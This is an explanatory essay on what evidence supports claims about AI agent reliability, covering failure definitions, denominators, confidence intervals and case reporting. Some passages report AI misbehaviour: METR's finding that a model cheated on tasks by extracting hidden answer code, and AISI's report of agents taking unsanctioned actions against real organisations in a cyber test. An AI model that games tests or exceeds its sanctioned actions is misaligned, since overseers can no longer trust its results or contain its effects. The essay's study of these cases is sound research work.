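# Evidence for claims about AI agent reliability drawn from one deployment

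## What does a claim about an agent's reliability assert?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over several steps by calling software tools and acting on what they return. An online shop might use one to handle refunds. The model reads a customer's message, looks up the order, checks the case against the shop's refund policy, and then refunds the money, declines, or hands the case to a member of staff. People who operate such agents often say that an agent has become reliable, that a new prompt improved it, or that it crossed a threshold last month and now works. These claims mean different things and need different evidence, but most are based on experience with one agent at one site.

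An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software around the model. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness determines what the model sees, which tools it may call, where the system keeps its state, when checks run, how it recovers from failures and when it stops. For example, Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code is a harness, and Claude is the model inside it (product documentation, cited in *What makes a harness a harness* (2026)). A shop can therefore change how its refund agent behaves without changing the model, by rewriting a prompt or allowing one more retry. Anthropic's testing guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, treats any test of "an agent" as a test of the harness and model together.

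A deployment is one agent in real use at one site, with its own tasks, users, harness and operators. A run is one attempt by the agent at one task.

### Capability and reliability

A reliable agent does a task each time, under varied conditions, and with bounded harm when it fails. Capability requires only that the agent can do the task. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) argues that a score from one attempt per task suits capability, but an operator who deploys an agent to customers needs to know how consistently it succeeds over repeated attempts. On one group of 48 tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, the model GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded at least once in three attempts on 54% of tasks and all three times on 31%. *Claw-Eval* (2026) made tool calls fail or stall at random. As the share of disturbed calls rose from none to 60%, the agents' chance of succeeding at least once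 in three attempts barely changed, while their chance of succeeding all three times fell sharply.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest attempt to say what reliability consists of. It looks at how aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing treat reliability and finds four recurring concerns.

Consistency means behaving the same way when the same task is repeated under the same conditions. One example of inconsistency is an airline refund agent that receives an identical request five times, approves it three times and denies it twice. Consistency differs from the average success rate. An agent with a 60% success rate may always succeed on the same 60% of tasks, so the operator can learn which tasks not to give it. Or it might have a 60% chance of success on every task, so the operator can't predict whether a given run will succeed.

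Robustness is how well an agent keeps performing when conditions change, such as when a tool times out, a database returns its columns in a different order, or a customer writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Predictability concerns whether the agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right, and whether that confidence helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones. An agent that reports 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers. Safety, as Rabanser and colleagues narrowly define it, is how often the agent breaks its rules and how bad the consequences are. Two file-management agents may both complete 80% of their tasks, but one may misname folders while the other deletes shared documents.

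Rabanser and colleagues then measured these properties in 15 models released over 24 months. They used two benchmarks: GAIA, with 165 tasks for a general assistant, and the airline part of τ-bench, a simulated customer-service desk, of which they kept 26 tasks after dropping 24 with errors. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, and injected faults into the tools. Across these releases, accuracy rose steadily but reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. The models mostly handled the tool faults, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. On the customer-service tasks, the most common rule violation was a wrong charge or refund.

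Rabanser and colleagues concede that two benchmarks, one of them with 26 tasks, and a single harness for each are a thin basis for a claim about agents in general. Another objection is that a capable enough model may be reliable without separate work on reliability. They agree that this holds at perfect accuracy, but reply that current agents are far from it. In *New Paper*, an essay on an earlier version of the work, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan offer the guess that unpredictable failures would stop mattering for high-stakes unattended use somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy.

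The essay also distinguishes accuracy, the rate of failures, from reliability, the nature of those failures. Operators who say "the agent is reliable now", however, usually mean that failures have become rare. Both usages are defensible, but anyone making a claim has to make clear which one they mean. The operators' usage is closer to the older engineering definition of reliability as the probability that a system performs its function without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues doubt that this definition transfers to agents, because nobody has agreed what counts as a failure, the range of demands is open-ended, and the conditions drift. The first two doubts are much weaker for a single deployment. A refund agent, for example, mostly receives refund requests, and its operator can write down what counts as a wrong refund.

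Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, hold that a reliability claim is meaningful only when it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the conditions it covers, and evidence from the exact configuration in use. Failure needs a careful definition because an agent can write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. Anthropic therefore distinguishes the record of what the agent wrote and did from the state of the world afterwards. To find out whether an agent issued a refund, for example, an evaluator would check the payment ledger.

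### Five claims about one refund agent

Suppose, then, that the shop's agent handled 400 refund requests in eight weeks, 50 a week, and that staff later checked every one against the ledger. They counted as a failure any payment of the wrong amount and any payment that the policy forbids. They found six failures: five in the first four weeks and one in the last four. At the start of week five the operator had rewritten the prompt so that the agent rereads the policy before it pays. All of this is invented, but the operator's possible conclusions are familiar ones:

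1. The agent can pay a refund that the policy forbids.
2. It gets about 1.5% of refunds wrong.
3. The new prompt lowered the failure rate.
4. The agent crossed a threshold in week five, and since then it works.
5. Refund agents built this way are reliable, in other shops as well.

In conversation these slide into one another. The same log supports them very unequally.

One verified run is enough to establish that **a failure can happen**. The operator needs to confirm that the money left the account and that the policy forbade it, but doesn't need a comparison or a count of successes. One run doesn't show how often the failure happens. Pan and colleagues use accounts of individual incidents to classify causes but refuse to compute rates from them, because a rate also requires a count of the opportunities to fail.

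**It happens at a certain rate.** The shop has the second count, 400 runs, so six failures give a rate of exactly 1.5% for the eight weeks. But the operator presumably cares about next month too. The runs on record are a sample of the population, which is all the runs that the claim is about. A confidence interval expresses how far the sample's rate may differ from the population's by chance. For six failures in 400 runs, the 95% interval is about 0.6% to 3.2%, so the upper end is more than five times the lower.

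*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains the "95%" as a property of the method. If people repeatedly compute such intervals from valid samples, 95% of the intervals will contain the true value. This doesn't mean that this particular interval has a 95% probability of containing it. Trained people make this mistake too. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 students, researchers and professionals and found misreadings in every group. For an operator, the more practical warning from Greenland and colleagues is that every interval rests on assumptions about how somebody collected the data and chose what to present. If the shop publishes these eight weeks because they went well, the interval overstates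 the agent's reliability, and the calculation won't reveal the problem.

One assumption is that the runs are independent, so that each adds new information. Suppose three of the six failures came from one customer who asked three times about the same order. The log then holds closer to four independent failures than six, and the interval should be wider. This problem is called clustering. *Agentic Interpretation* (2026) acknowledges it in its own data, where 200 runs come from only 73 tasks and so carry less information than 200 separate tasks would. The size of the effect varies, so it is worth checking. In *OpenGameEval* (2026), a benchmark of programming inside a game engine, 84 tasks share 11 game worlds, but recomputing the uncertainty by world instead of by task increased it by only 6% on average.

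The sample also has to resemble the population. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, point out that repeating the same tasks more often cannot correct an unrepresentative mix. They imagine an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on one task and 80% on another. If the hard task makes up three quarters of the work, the agent succeeds 35% of the time overall. If the proportions are reversed, the same agent succeeds 65% of the time.

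**A change lowered the rate.** The shop's failure rate fell from 2.5% before the new prompt to 0.5% after it, but this fivefold drop could easily be luck. If the prompt did nothing, each of the six failures was about as likely to come before the change as after it, and a split at least as lopsided as five to one would happen about 22% of the time.

The difference could also come from something else that changed in the same weeks. Perhaps the first month followed Christmas and brought unwanted gifts, missing receipts and orders with several items, while the second brought simple returns. The season would then be a confounder, a factor that changed along with the supposed cause and could explain the result by itself. More runs would reduce the effect of luck but not of the season, because even 40,000 requests split at the same date would carry the same seasonal difference.

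The log would also be poor evidence if the prompt did work. Suppose the new prompt cut the rate from 2.5% to 0.5%. With 200 runs on each side, Fisher's exact test, a standard choice for counts this small, would detect the improvement only about one time in five. This probability of detecting a difference of a given size, if it exists, is called the test's power. A shop that dropped the prompt after seeing no clear difference might well have dropped a good fix.

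Benchmarks have the same problem, even with far more data. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that detecting a two-point gain with 80% power takes about nine passes through a benchmark for each agent, and detecting a one-point gain takes 36. *OpenGameEval* made 16 attempts at each of its 84 tasks, yet the smallest difference it could detect with the same power was about nine points for a typical pair of models. The results differ because they concern different populations. Nine passes are enough to average out the variation between runs on one fixed set of tasks. The *OpenGameEval* figure also allows for variation in which tasks are in the set, which extra passes do not reduce. An operator who wants to know how reliable an agent will be for next month's customers has to allow for both kinds of variation.

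An agent's measured success rate can differ between runs even when nobody has changed the agent. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports two runs of an unchanged agent on the same simulated retail tasks, three days apart. The success rate was the same both times, but the interval around the difference ran from about −7 to +7 points. If someone had changed the prompt between the runs and seen a four-point gain, they would have had no good reason to credit the prompt.

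**The rate changed abruptly.** This phase-transition claim is about the shape of the change as well as its direction. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a well-known claim of this kind about a change in coding agents in December 2025. The shop's evidence for its own version is the dates of six failures, say one in week one, two in week two, and one each in weeks three, four and seven. Those dates fit a slow decline about as well as a sudden drop at week five, and they don't rule out a constant rate with some luck. At 50 requests a week and a failure rate of 1.5%, the operator should expect less than one failure a week, so a week without any is unremarkable and a run of such weeks cannot date a change very well.

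**The finding holds elsewhere.** A claim about refund agents in other shops is about a population of deployments, and the log contains only one. That would be true even if it had 40,000 rows, because they would all come from the same policy, customers, tools and staff. There is also some reason to expect shops to differ. Princeton's *Key Findings* reports that, in measurements by Rabanser and colleagues, the same agent's scores on the four dimensions varied substantially between the two benchmarks. The log does show that an agent of this build can pay a forbidden refund, so a second shop can check its own ledger for that failure. It would have to measure its own rate, though, rather than assume the 1.5% applies.

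## What can a report from one deployment establish?

If the refund shop published its eight weeks of experience, it would be writing a case report, an account of what happened in one deployment without a comparison group. Case reports have survived throughout the history of medicine largely because they pick up things nobody was looking for. Nissen and Wynn (2014), in *The clinical case report*, give the example of thalidomide, a sedative that doctors prescribed to pregnant women. The medical profession's first published warning about birth defects was a letter to the *Lancet* in 1961. According to *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, case reports were part of the evidence for withdrawing 71% of the medicines taken off the market because of side effects between 1953 and 2013. But anecdotal reports have been the main evidence for 35% of withdrawals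 since 2000, down from 85% in the 1950s.

The thalidomide letter could not prove that the drug caused the defects, since some children are born with malformations anyway. An agent's operator is often better placed than a doctor to find the cause, because the operator can read the log of the failed run, find the faulty step and rerun it with the same input. The model may answer differently when rerun, but the software around it usually behaves the same way. A well-documented report of one agent failure can therefore establish both that the failure happened and how it happened.

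### Tracing a failure to its cause

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 failures of one personal assistant between 9 April and 2 June 2026. The assistant runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends summaries to its user over WhatsApp and Discord. All 22 failures were silent, meaning that every automated check showed a healthy system.

One failure began with a malformed character in text the assistant had collected. The character cut short a request to a language model, which produced an error message. A logging function printed that message to the same channel the script used for data, so the script saved a batch of error messages as if they were findings. A language model was then told to look for themes in them. It wrote an analysis of a nonexistent "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a site that hosts AI models), and the assistant sent this to the user as a routine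 digest.

Wu calls this kind of failure "fail-plausible", meaning that the system turns an internal error into fluent text that fits the context but is false. If the system had crashed instead, the user might have noticed that the digest was missing.

Wu made four fixes and gives most of the credit to one, which sends diagnostic messages to a separate channel. Error messages no longer enter the data, which is enough to show, without statistics, that the fix stopped the assistant from inventing stories based on them. The case doesn't show whether the assistant now invents fewer stories overall. In another incident, which involved no error message, the model received a correct but unlabelled list of research papers, inferred that the user's project must have shipped, and announced a release that never happened.

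Wu sorts the failures into five classes by how the error escaped notice. The largest, with eight incidents, covers steps that somebody forgot and diagnostic tools that didn't work. For example, a backup failed for 60 days because macOS denied it access to an external disk. macOS also blocked the tools that Wu used to investigate, and the assistant's software recorded their empty output as normal. Another class, with five incidents, covers errors that software discarded or passed on without their cause. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) reports the same mechanism in an unrelated system. A model rejected one of its settings, the harness discarded the error, and every task failed after a single model call while the log looked plausible. This independent case makes it less likely that the mechanism is specific to Wu's setup.

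The best argument for anecdotes is that they reveal failures nobody thought to test for. Wu's assistant had 4,286 unit tests (automated checks of individual pieces of code) and a daily audit with hundreds more checks. Wu examined why the audit had missed 15 of the incidents. In 12 of them, nobody had thought to check for that kind of problem. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that testing before deployment in general covers the failures testers anticipate, while real use produces others.

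### Cases without a denominator

Four of Wu's 22 incidents (18%) involved fabricated text. This doesn't show how likely a given digest is to be false, because Wu doesn't report how many digests the assistant sent. Nissen and Wynn describe such cases as a numerator without a denominator. Four false digests out of 200 would be alarming, but four out of 20,000 would be much less so.

Collecting more cases doesn't help us estimate how often agents fail. The FDA, the American medicines regulator, collects side-effect reports on a large scale but warns that they can't be used to calculate how often a side effect occurs. Many events go unreported, publicity changes how many people report, and a patient and a manufacturer may both report the same event. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which collects public disclosures about AI agents, carries a similar warning. Its largest block of records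 comes from one research site, and companies with mature disclosure programmes appear more often than companies that keep quiet.

Selection can also make a percentage look more meaningful than it is. Wu reports that the audit prevented none of the 15 incidents, and concludes that audits stop old failures from returning but don't predict new ones. That may be true, but Wu's collection contains only failures that got past every automated check. A problem the audit caught in time would not have become an incident, so the audit's score was bound to be close to zero however good it was. Wu makes this point about the unit tests but not about the audit.

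Wu's estimate that a person reading the output discovered about 70% of the failures has a similar weakness. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. A collection that includes the failures monitors caught should give a lower figure, although the systems are very different, so selection needn't explain the whole gap. Wu also concedes that the 70% may reflect an unusually attentive operator.

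To learn how common a failure mechanism is, researchers must also examine systems where nothing went wrong. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak, 2026) does this for one way agents lose their memory. Many operators run agents in containers, software packages that a hosting platform may stop and replace at any time. If an agent keeps its conversations only in the running program, a restart erases them. Mastouri and colleagues examined 433 publicly available agent systems built with the LangGraph framework. Of these, 265 needed to keep such information between requests, and 99 of those (37.4%) would lose it on a restart. The researchers then triggered restarts and similar events on 12 systems, and 14 of the 16 violations they had predicted caused failures. The 37.4% is the share of systems with the flaw, so an operator who wants to know how often customers will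 lose a conversation also needs to know how often the containers restart.

### Which deployments people write about

Suppose 100 shops run the same refund agent, each shop handles 400 requests, and the agent's true failure rate is 1.5% at every shop. By chance, about two of the shops will see one failure or none. If only those two publish, readers will see failure rates of 0.25% or lower, even though both shops recorded their results accurately.

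Published case reports in medicine rarely describe failures. Nissen and Wynn cite one study in which only 5% of the case reports in the *Lancet* described treatment failures, and another in which 99.1% of 435 dental case reports described a success. Companies that build or sell agents probably have no more reason than dentists to publish their failures. Incident collections are skewed in the opposite direction because they leave out tasks that agents complete correctly, such as issuing a refund. Published accounts can therefore make agents look better or worse than they are, depending on the kind of account.

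An operator can also choose the period after seeing the data. At the refund shop's volume and a constant failure rate of 1.5%, a fortnight chosen in advance has about a 22% chance of passing without a failure. An operator who searches an eight-week log for a failure-free fortnight has about a 74% chance of finding one, even though the agent hasn't changed.

Results are also less certain when a system's builder does the grading. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), the builder of a harness scored it against a 30-item checklist, having written both the checklist and the scoring rule, and no second rater checked the scores. The paper discloses this, and Wu likewise discloses classifying the 22 incidents with Claude, which had helped to build the system. One of Wu's classifications looks doubtful. Wu says that a language model turned bad input into false text in all four fabrication incidents,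 but in one of them the call to the model had failed and a simple text filter produced the misleading output. An independent rater might have put that incident in a different class, which would have reduced the number of fabrication incidents by a quarter.

### Helwig's 85 failures

Unlike Wu, Helwig (2026) supplies a denominator. *Memory as Infrastructure* describes eight months of work with Claude Code on one research codebase of 633,446 lines. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so Claude Code condenses long conversations and loses details. Helwig's memory software, SIx Harness, stores past decisions and shows the relevant ones to the agent again. It works through hooks, small programs that run automatically at set moments, such as when a session starts or a prompt arrives.

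The hooks ran 78,933 times and failed 85 times. Helwig sorted the failures by cause:

- 20 came on the first day of logging, when Windows rejected characters in the text.
- 34 were database faults.
- 17 occurred while the software was saving material from sessions.
- 14 came from stray control characters that broke the search function.

Of the 85 failures, 84 happened between 2 and 21 July 2026, and the last happened on 10 August. He found and fixed the cause of nearly all of them. Four stopped by themselves, which he records as luck.

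All of these are failures of the memory software, so citing Helwig's record as "85 agent errors in 79,000 attempts" misreads it. If a hook ran correctly while Claude wrote bad code, the log wouldn't show the bad code. An error of the agent's own occurred early in the project, when in three sessions in a row it proposed building a subsystem that already existed, although it had the design documents each time.

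Dividing the two numbers gives an average of one failure in about 930 hook runs, but almost all the failures fell in the first three weeks, so the average describes neither the early period nor the later one. Some runs also gave the hook far less opportunity to fail than others. Over ten days in August, 54 of the 68 prompts triggered no search of the memory, so the hook had almost nothing to do on those prompts.

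The project lasted eight months, but the count covers only 2 July to 30 August. The 84 early failures fell in the first three weeks of counting. Helwig describes these as the memory subsystem's first three weeks, but by his own timeline the core of the software had been in use since 24 May. Nobody counted failures during the five weeks before 2 July, so we can't tell from the log whether the software failed more or less often when it was new.

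Helwig also stresses that the final 20 days were free of failures. That period starts right after the last failure, so one could find a similar stretch in most logs by looking back. Half of it falls in the ten days in August when the load was about a sixth of the usual level. Even if the period had been chosen in advance, the absence of failures would only put an upper limit on the failure rate.

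His claim that none of the 85 failures was silent is close to true by definition, since a list of recorded failures can't include an unrecorded one. He does restrict the claim to the kinds of failure he designed the software to record, and he names the gaps, such as a crash before the hook writes its log entry. The design is still good, because the software checks at the start of each session whether every hook that should have run did run. Such a check might have caught a fault in *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, where one part of the program never called the function that saves memories, so the store stayed empty without any error.

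Helwig acknowledges the limits of his evidence, which comes from one project with one operator. He never ran the project without the harness for comparison, and over the same months the models, the tools and his own skill at using them all improved. He and Claude built the system, ran it and judged whether its reminders were relevant. Claude also derived the paper's numbers and helped write the paper. Helwig published the code and the database queries but not the logs, which contain details of the project, so outsiders can check his method but not his counts.

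Helwig most wants to know how much repeated work the memory prevented. Logs can't show this because they don't record work that didn't happen. So on 30 August he published a plan for a test he had not yet run. For 14 days the software will still identify when to warn the agent that something already exists, but it will withhold the warnings. Helwig and Claude will then separately judge whether the agent began to rebuild something that already existed, and compare the result with the 14 days before the test. Two or more such cases, with fewer in the earlier period, would support the claim that the warnings help. No cases, despite at least five withheld warnings, would count against it. Helwig will treat any other result as inconclusive. He promises to publish the result whatever it is, and invites other teams to run the same test on their own projects.

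Fixing the period and the rules in advance prevents anyone from choosing a flattering fortnight afterwards, but the test could easily be inconclusive. In the ten quiet days in August, only one of the software's reminders came in response to a person's prompt. At that rate, a fortnight would produce one or two withheld warnings, well short of five. A busier fortnight might produce enough, but the graders would still be Helwig and Claude unless another team takes up the invitation.

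### What a report should state

*The CARE guidelines* (Gagnier, Kienle and colleagues, 2013) set out a 13-item checklist for medical case reports, because the quality of those reports was uneven. The guidelines cite a study of 1,316 case reports from emergency medicine, more than half of which left out information about the main treatment. Twenty-seven participants agreed on the items, which include the patient's history, a dated timeline, the other diagnoses that the doctors considered, every change of treatment with the reason for it, and any unexpected harm. The guidelines cover the quality of the information and deliberately leave aside whether the treatment caused the outcome.

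Researchers have started to borrow from medicine in this way. *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (2026) follows STROBE, the corresponding checklist for observational studies, in its studies of groups of agents. For a single deployment, much of CARE carries over directly. The patient's history becomes a list of model, prompt and harness versions. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) would add the agent's tools and their versions, its permissions and the state of its memory. The timeline should say when the deployment started, when counting started and why it stopped, which would have made Helwig's "first three weeks" clear. The record of treatment changes becomes a change log. The refund shop's log should include the new prompt in week five and any change in the refund policy or in the staff who check the payments.

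CARE has no item for a denominator, because a case report usually concerns one patient. An agent's operator should report one, since software can log every run. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) examined evaluations and incident reports and found none that recorded enough to estimate how often agents escape control. It proposes keeping one record per attempt. For the shop, that means one row per refund request, including requests the agent passed to staff.

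A report's definition of failure deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. The refund shop counted incorrect and forbidden payments as failures, but not refunds that were owed and never paid, so an agent that refused every refund would have had no recorded failures.

The report should also say who graded the runs and whether they had a stake in the result. Wu would add how long each failure stayed hidden and who finally noticed it. Last come the exclusions. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), a study of whether agents report their own progress correctly, sets a good example by listing every deployment that it planned to test, how many it admitted, and the reason for each exclusion. Helwig and Wu cover most of these items, with a few gaps:

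| Item | Helwig | Wu |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | SIx Harness 0.2.2 with Claude Code; Claude models not named | Qwen3-235B as the main model; eight model providers |
| Dates | Software in use from 24 May; counting from 2 July to 30 August 2026 | 9 April to 2 June 2026 |
| Change log | Fixes described for each group of failures | Public written analysis of each incident |
| Denominator | 78,933 hook runs | None |
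| Definition of failure | A hook run that logged a failure | A fault in production that automated checks missed for a time |
| Who graded | Software for hook failures; Helwig and Claude for the relevance of reminders | Wu and Claude |
| Left out | Five test reminders | Failures that were obvious at once, and any that nobody has noticed yet |

People may not use a reporting checklist even when one exists. *The reporting requirements of case reports* looked at the 50 medical journals that publish the most case reports and found that 76% gave authors no reporting guideline, while 10% required CARE. An operator who writes about an agent on a company blog has no editor to require a checklist, so readers who want the denominator will usually have to ask for it.

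## How is a failure rate estimated from an agent's records?

An operator who keeps one row per run can calculate a failure rate with a single division. Someone must first decide what counts as a failure, what to divide by and which runs to exclude. These decisions can change the rate more than chance does.

### What counts as a failure

In June 2026 METR (2026), a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, for instance, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.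 The estimate depended on how METR scored such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't regard any of these numbers as a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts isn't neutral, because it removes runs based on what the model did in them. It also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the interval is enormous. Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the question is whether the model can do the work as instructed, which is presumably what most employers want to know.

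METR computes time horizons, which are not failure rates, from the same kind of pass and fail marks. The refund shop must make a similar choice about how to count requests that its agent passes to staff. Suppose the agent passed on 40 of the 400 requests. If these count as failures, the shop has 46 failures in 400 requests, or 11.5%. If they count as successes, the rate stays at 1.5%, and if the shop leaves them out, it is six in 360, or 1.7%. An owner who bought the agent to save staff time might insist on the 11.5% figure, while one who mainly fears wrong payments would want the 1.5% figure. The shop can avoid this disagreement by reporting the 40 requests separately.

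A recorded success can also fail further checks. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) re-examined 84 passes recorded on a benchmark of professional tasks. They checked whether the benchmark's own grader gave the same verdict again, whether the agent had actually computed its answer, whether its closing report was true, and whether the task's result held over five repeats. Only 19 of the 84 cleared every check. The other 65 weren't all false passes, because a correct run fails the last check if its repeats turn out differently. But the 84 passes supported a much weaker claim than anyone taking them at face value would probably have realised.

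### What to divide by

The refund shop divided its six failures by 400 requests, but it could have used several other units. Suppose the agent paid 240 of the requests and made 4,000 tool calls in all, the requests came from 370 customers, and three of the six failures involved the same customer.

| Unit | Units with a failure | All units | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call | 6 | 4,000 | 0.15% |
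| Customer | 4 | 370 | 1.1% |
| Refund request | 6 | 400 | 1.5% |
| Payment | 6 | 240 | 2.5% |
| Week | 5 | 8 | 63% |

All of these rates correctly describe the same eight weeks. The rate per tool call looks best, but customers request refunds rather than individual calls, and a refund that takes ten calls has ten chances to go wrong. The weekly rate looks very bad, and it would rise just because the shop became busier. The rate per payment is arguably the most informative, since a failure here means a wrong or forbidden payment. An agent could lower its rate per request by declining more requests, without becoming any better at paying.

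Companies testing self-driving cars in California report each time a car leaves autonomous mode. Pan and colleagues show that ranking four of these companies by the number of these events per mile gives a different order from ranking them by the total number.

The failures and the opportunities must also come from the same runs. Suppose the shop's staff check only the 50 requests that led to complaints and find six wrong payments. Six in 50 is not the agent's failure rate, because those requests are an unusually bad selection. Six in 400 is not the rate either, because it counts the other 350 as fine when nobody checked them. Even a full check will miss failures that don't show in the ledger, and any mistakes the graders make will affect the result.

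Some studies leave out runs that never finished. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) gives no score to a run that stops early, for instance because it exhausts its budget, and reports the completion rate separately. Sediqin and colleagues drop runs that failed for reasons such as exhausted credit or a dead test environment. Excluding such runs makes sense for comparing agents, since the agent didn't cause the outage, but less sense for a claim about a deployment. A customer whose refund request stalls doesn't get the refund, whichever component broke.

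### How far chance could move the rate

Once the shop has settled on six failures in 400 requests, it needs an interval around the 1.5%. The textbook method treats the observed rate as if it followed a bell curve. With p for the observed rate and n for the number of runs, the 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

This normal approximation works well for large samples with plenty of failures and successes. It works poorly for reliable agents because it calculates uncertainty from the observed failure rate. If an agent fails unusually rarely in a sample by chance, the formula gives a narrower interval as well as a lower rate. One failure in 40 runs gives an interval from −2.3% to 7.3%, and a sample without failures gives an interval of zero width.

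Wilson's method goes through all possible true rates and keeps those under which the observed count would be unsurprising. It calculates the uncertainty from each candidate rate instead of from the observed one. With z = 1.96, the result is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The Clopper-Pearson method uses the exact probability of each possible failure count instead of a bell-curve approximation. The upper end of its interval is the failure rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing as few failures as were observed, or fewer. The lower end is the rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing that many or more. The interval contains the true rate in at least 95% of samples, and usually in more, so it tends to be wider than necessary.

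| Method | 6 failures in 400 | 1 in 40 | 10 in 122 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0.3% to 2.7% | −2.3% to 7.3% | 3.3% to 13.1% |
| Wilson | 0.7% to 3.2% | 0.4% to 12.9% | 4.5% to 14.4% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.6% to 3.2% | 0.1% to 13.2% | 4.0% to 14.6% |

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested these methods on simulated results with known success rates, drawn evenly from 0 to 100%. They counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, and they did worse on smaller samples. They recommend Wilson's interval or a simple Bayesian one, and consider Clopper-Pearson too cautious.

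The 2.5-point shortfall comes from simulations in which most success rates were far from 100%, and it can be much larger when failures are rare. Suppose an agent's true failure rate is 1.5% and somebody checks 100 runs. About 22% of such samples will contain no failures, and for each of those the normal approximation gives an interval containing only zero. A nominal 95% interval would therefore contain the true rate less than 80% of the time.

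Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the normal approximation for evaluations with many questions, and Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works with thousands. But when an agent rarely fails, the number of failures matters as much as the number of runs, and the shop's 400 runs contain only six failures.

Free software makes the better intervals just as easy to compute. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes one such library and warns that both the Wilson and the Clopper-Pearson intervals assume independent results. The choice between the two barely matters for the shop. Its estimate depends far more on whether it counts 40 handovers as failures, and no interval accounts for that decision.

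### Ten runs out of 122

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the government. AISI's *Incident Report*, from August 2026, describes a test in which agents with internet access worked on a cybersecurity challenge. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions and found no evidence that they caused harm.

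Ten of the 122 runs went wrong, a rate of 8.2%, with a Wilson interval of 4.5% to 14.4%. Dividing the 19 actions by 122 gives about 0.16 actions per run, which isn't the share of runs that went wrong, because one run could include several actions.

The 8.2% is an average over seven models with very different rates. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, spread over nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none in 44 runs. If AISI had run Mythos 5 more often, the combined rate would have gone up without any model behaving differently. The separate rates are more useful to someone deploying one of these models, but they are less certain. The Wilson interval for Mythos 5 alone runs from 11% to 35%.

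None of these is a deployment rate. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and the public can't buy the models in that configuration. The challenge was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it couldn't be solved within the rules. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings.

The interval is too narrow even as a description of this test. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity, and one agent left accounts and other material on the internet that later agents found and used. An unsanctioned action in one run therefore made others more likely, so the ten runs provide less information than ten independent observations would.

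### When runs resemble each other

AISI's agents influenced each other directly. More commonly, runs resemble each other because they share a task. Suppose an evaluator runs an agent ten times on each of 20 tasks. All ten runs of a hard task will tend to fail, so the tenth run adds much less information than the first run of a new task would.

Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect:

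design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of runs per task and r is the correlation between two runs of the same task. If all tasks are equally hard, r is 0 and the design effect is 1, so the runs count as independent. If each task gives the same result on every run, r is 1 and a task's ten runs count as one. The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging m independent results divides the variance by m, and correlation between the results multiplies the variance of their average by the design effect.

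With r = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the evaluator's 200 runs carry as much information as 200/5.5, or about 36, independent runs. If 20 of the 200 runs failed, Wilson's interval would be 6.6% to 14.9% if the runs were independent, but it is 3.8% to 23.9% with the effective sample of about 36.

Repeating the same 20 tasks more often adds little information. Running each task 100 times would produce 2,000 runs, but they would be only about as informative as 40 independent runs, and further repeats could not raise that figure above 40. Running 200 different tasks once each would be as informative as 200 independent runs.

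This calculation is for claims about tasks that the evaluator didn't try, for which the 200 runs are as precise as 36 runs on randomly drawn tasks. If an agent does the same 20 jobs every night and nothing else, only the variation between runs matters, and the same 200 runs are as precise as 400 runs on randomly drawn tasks.

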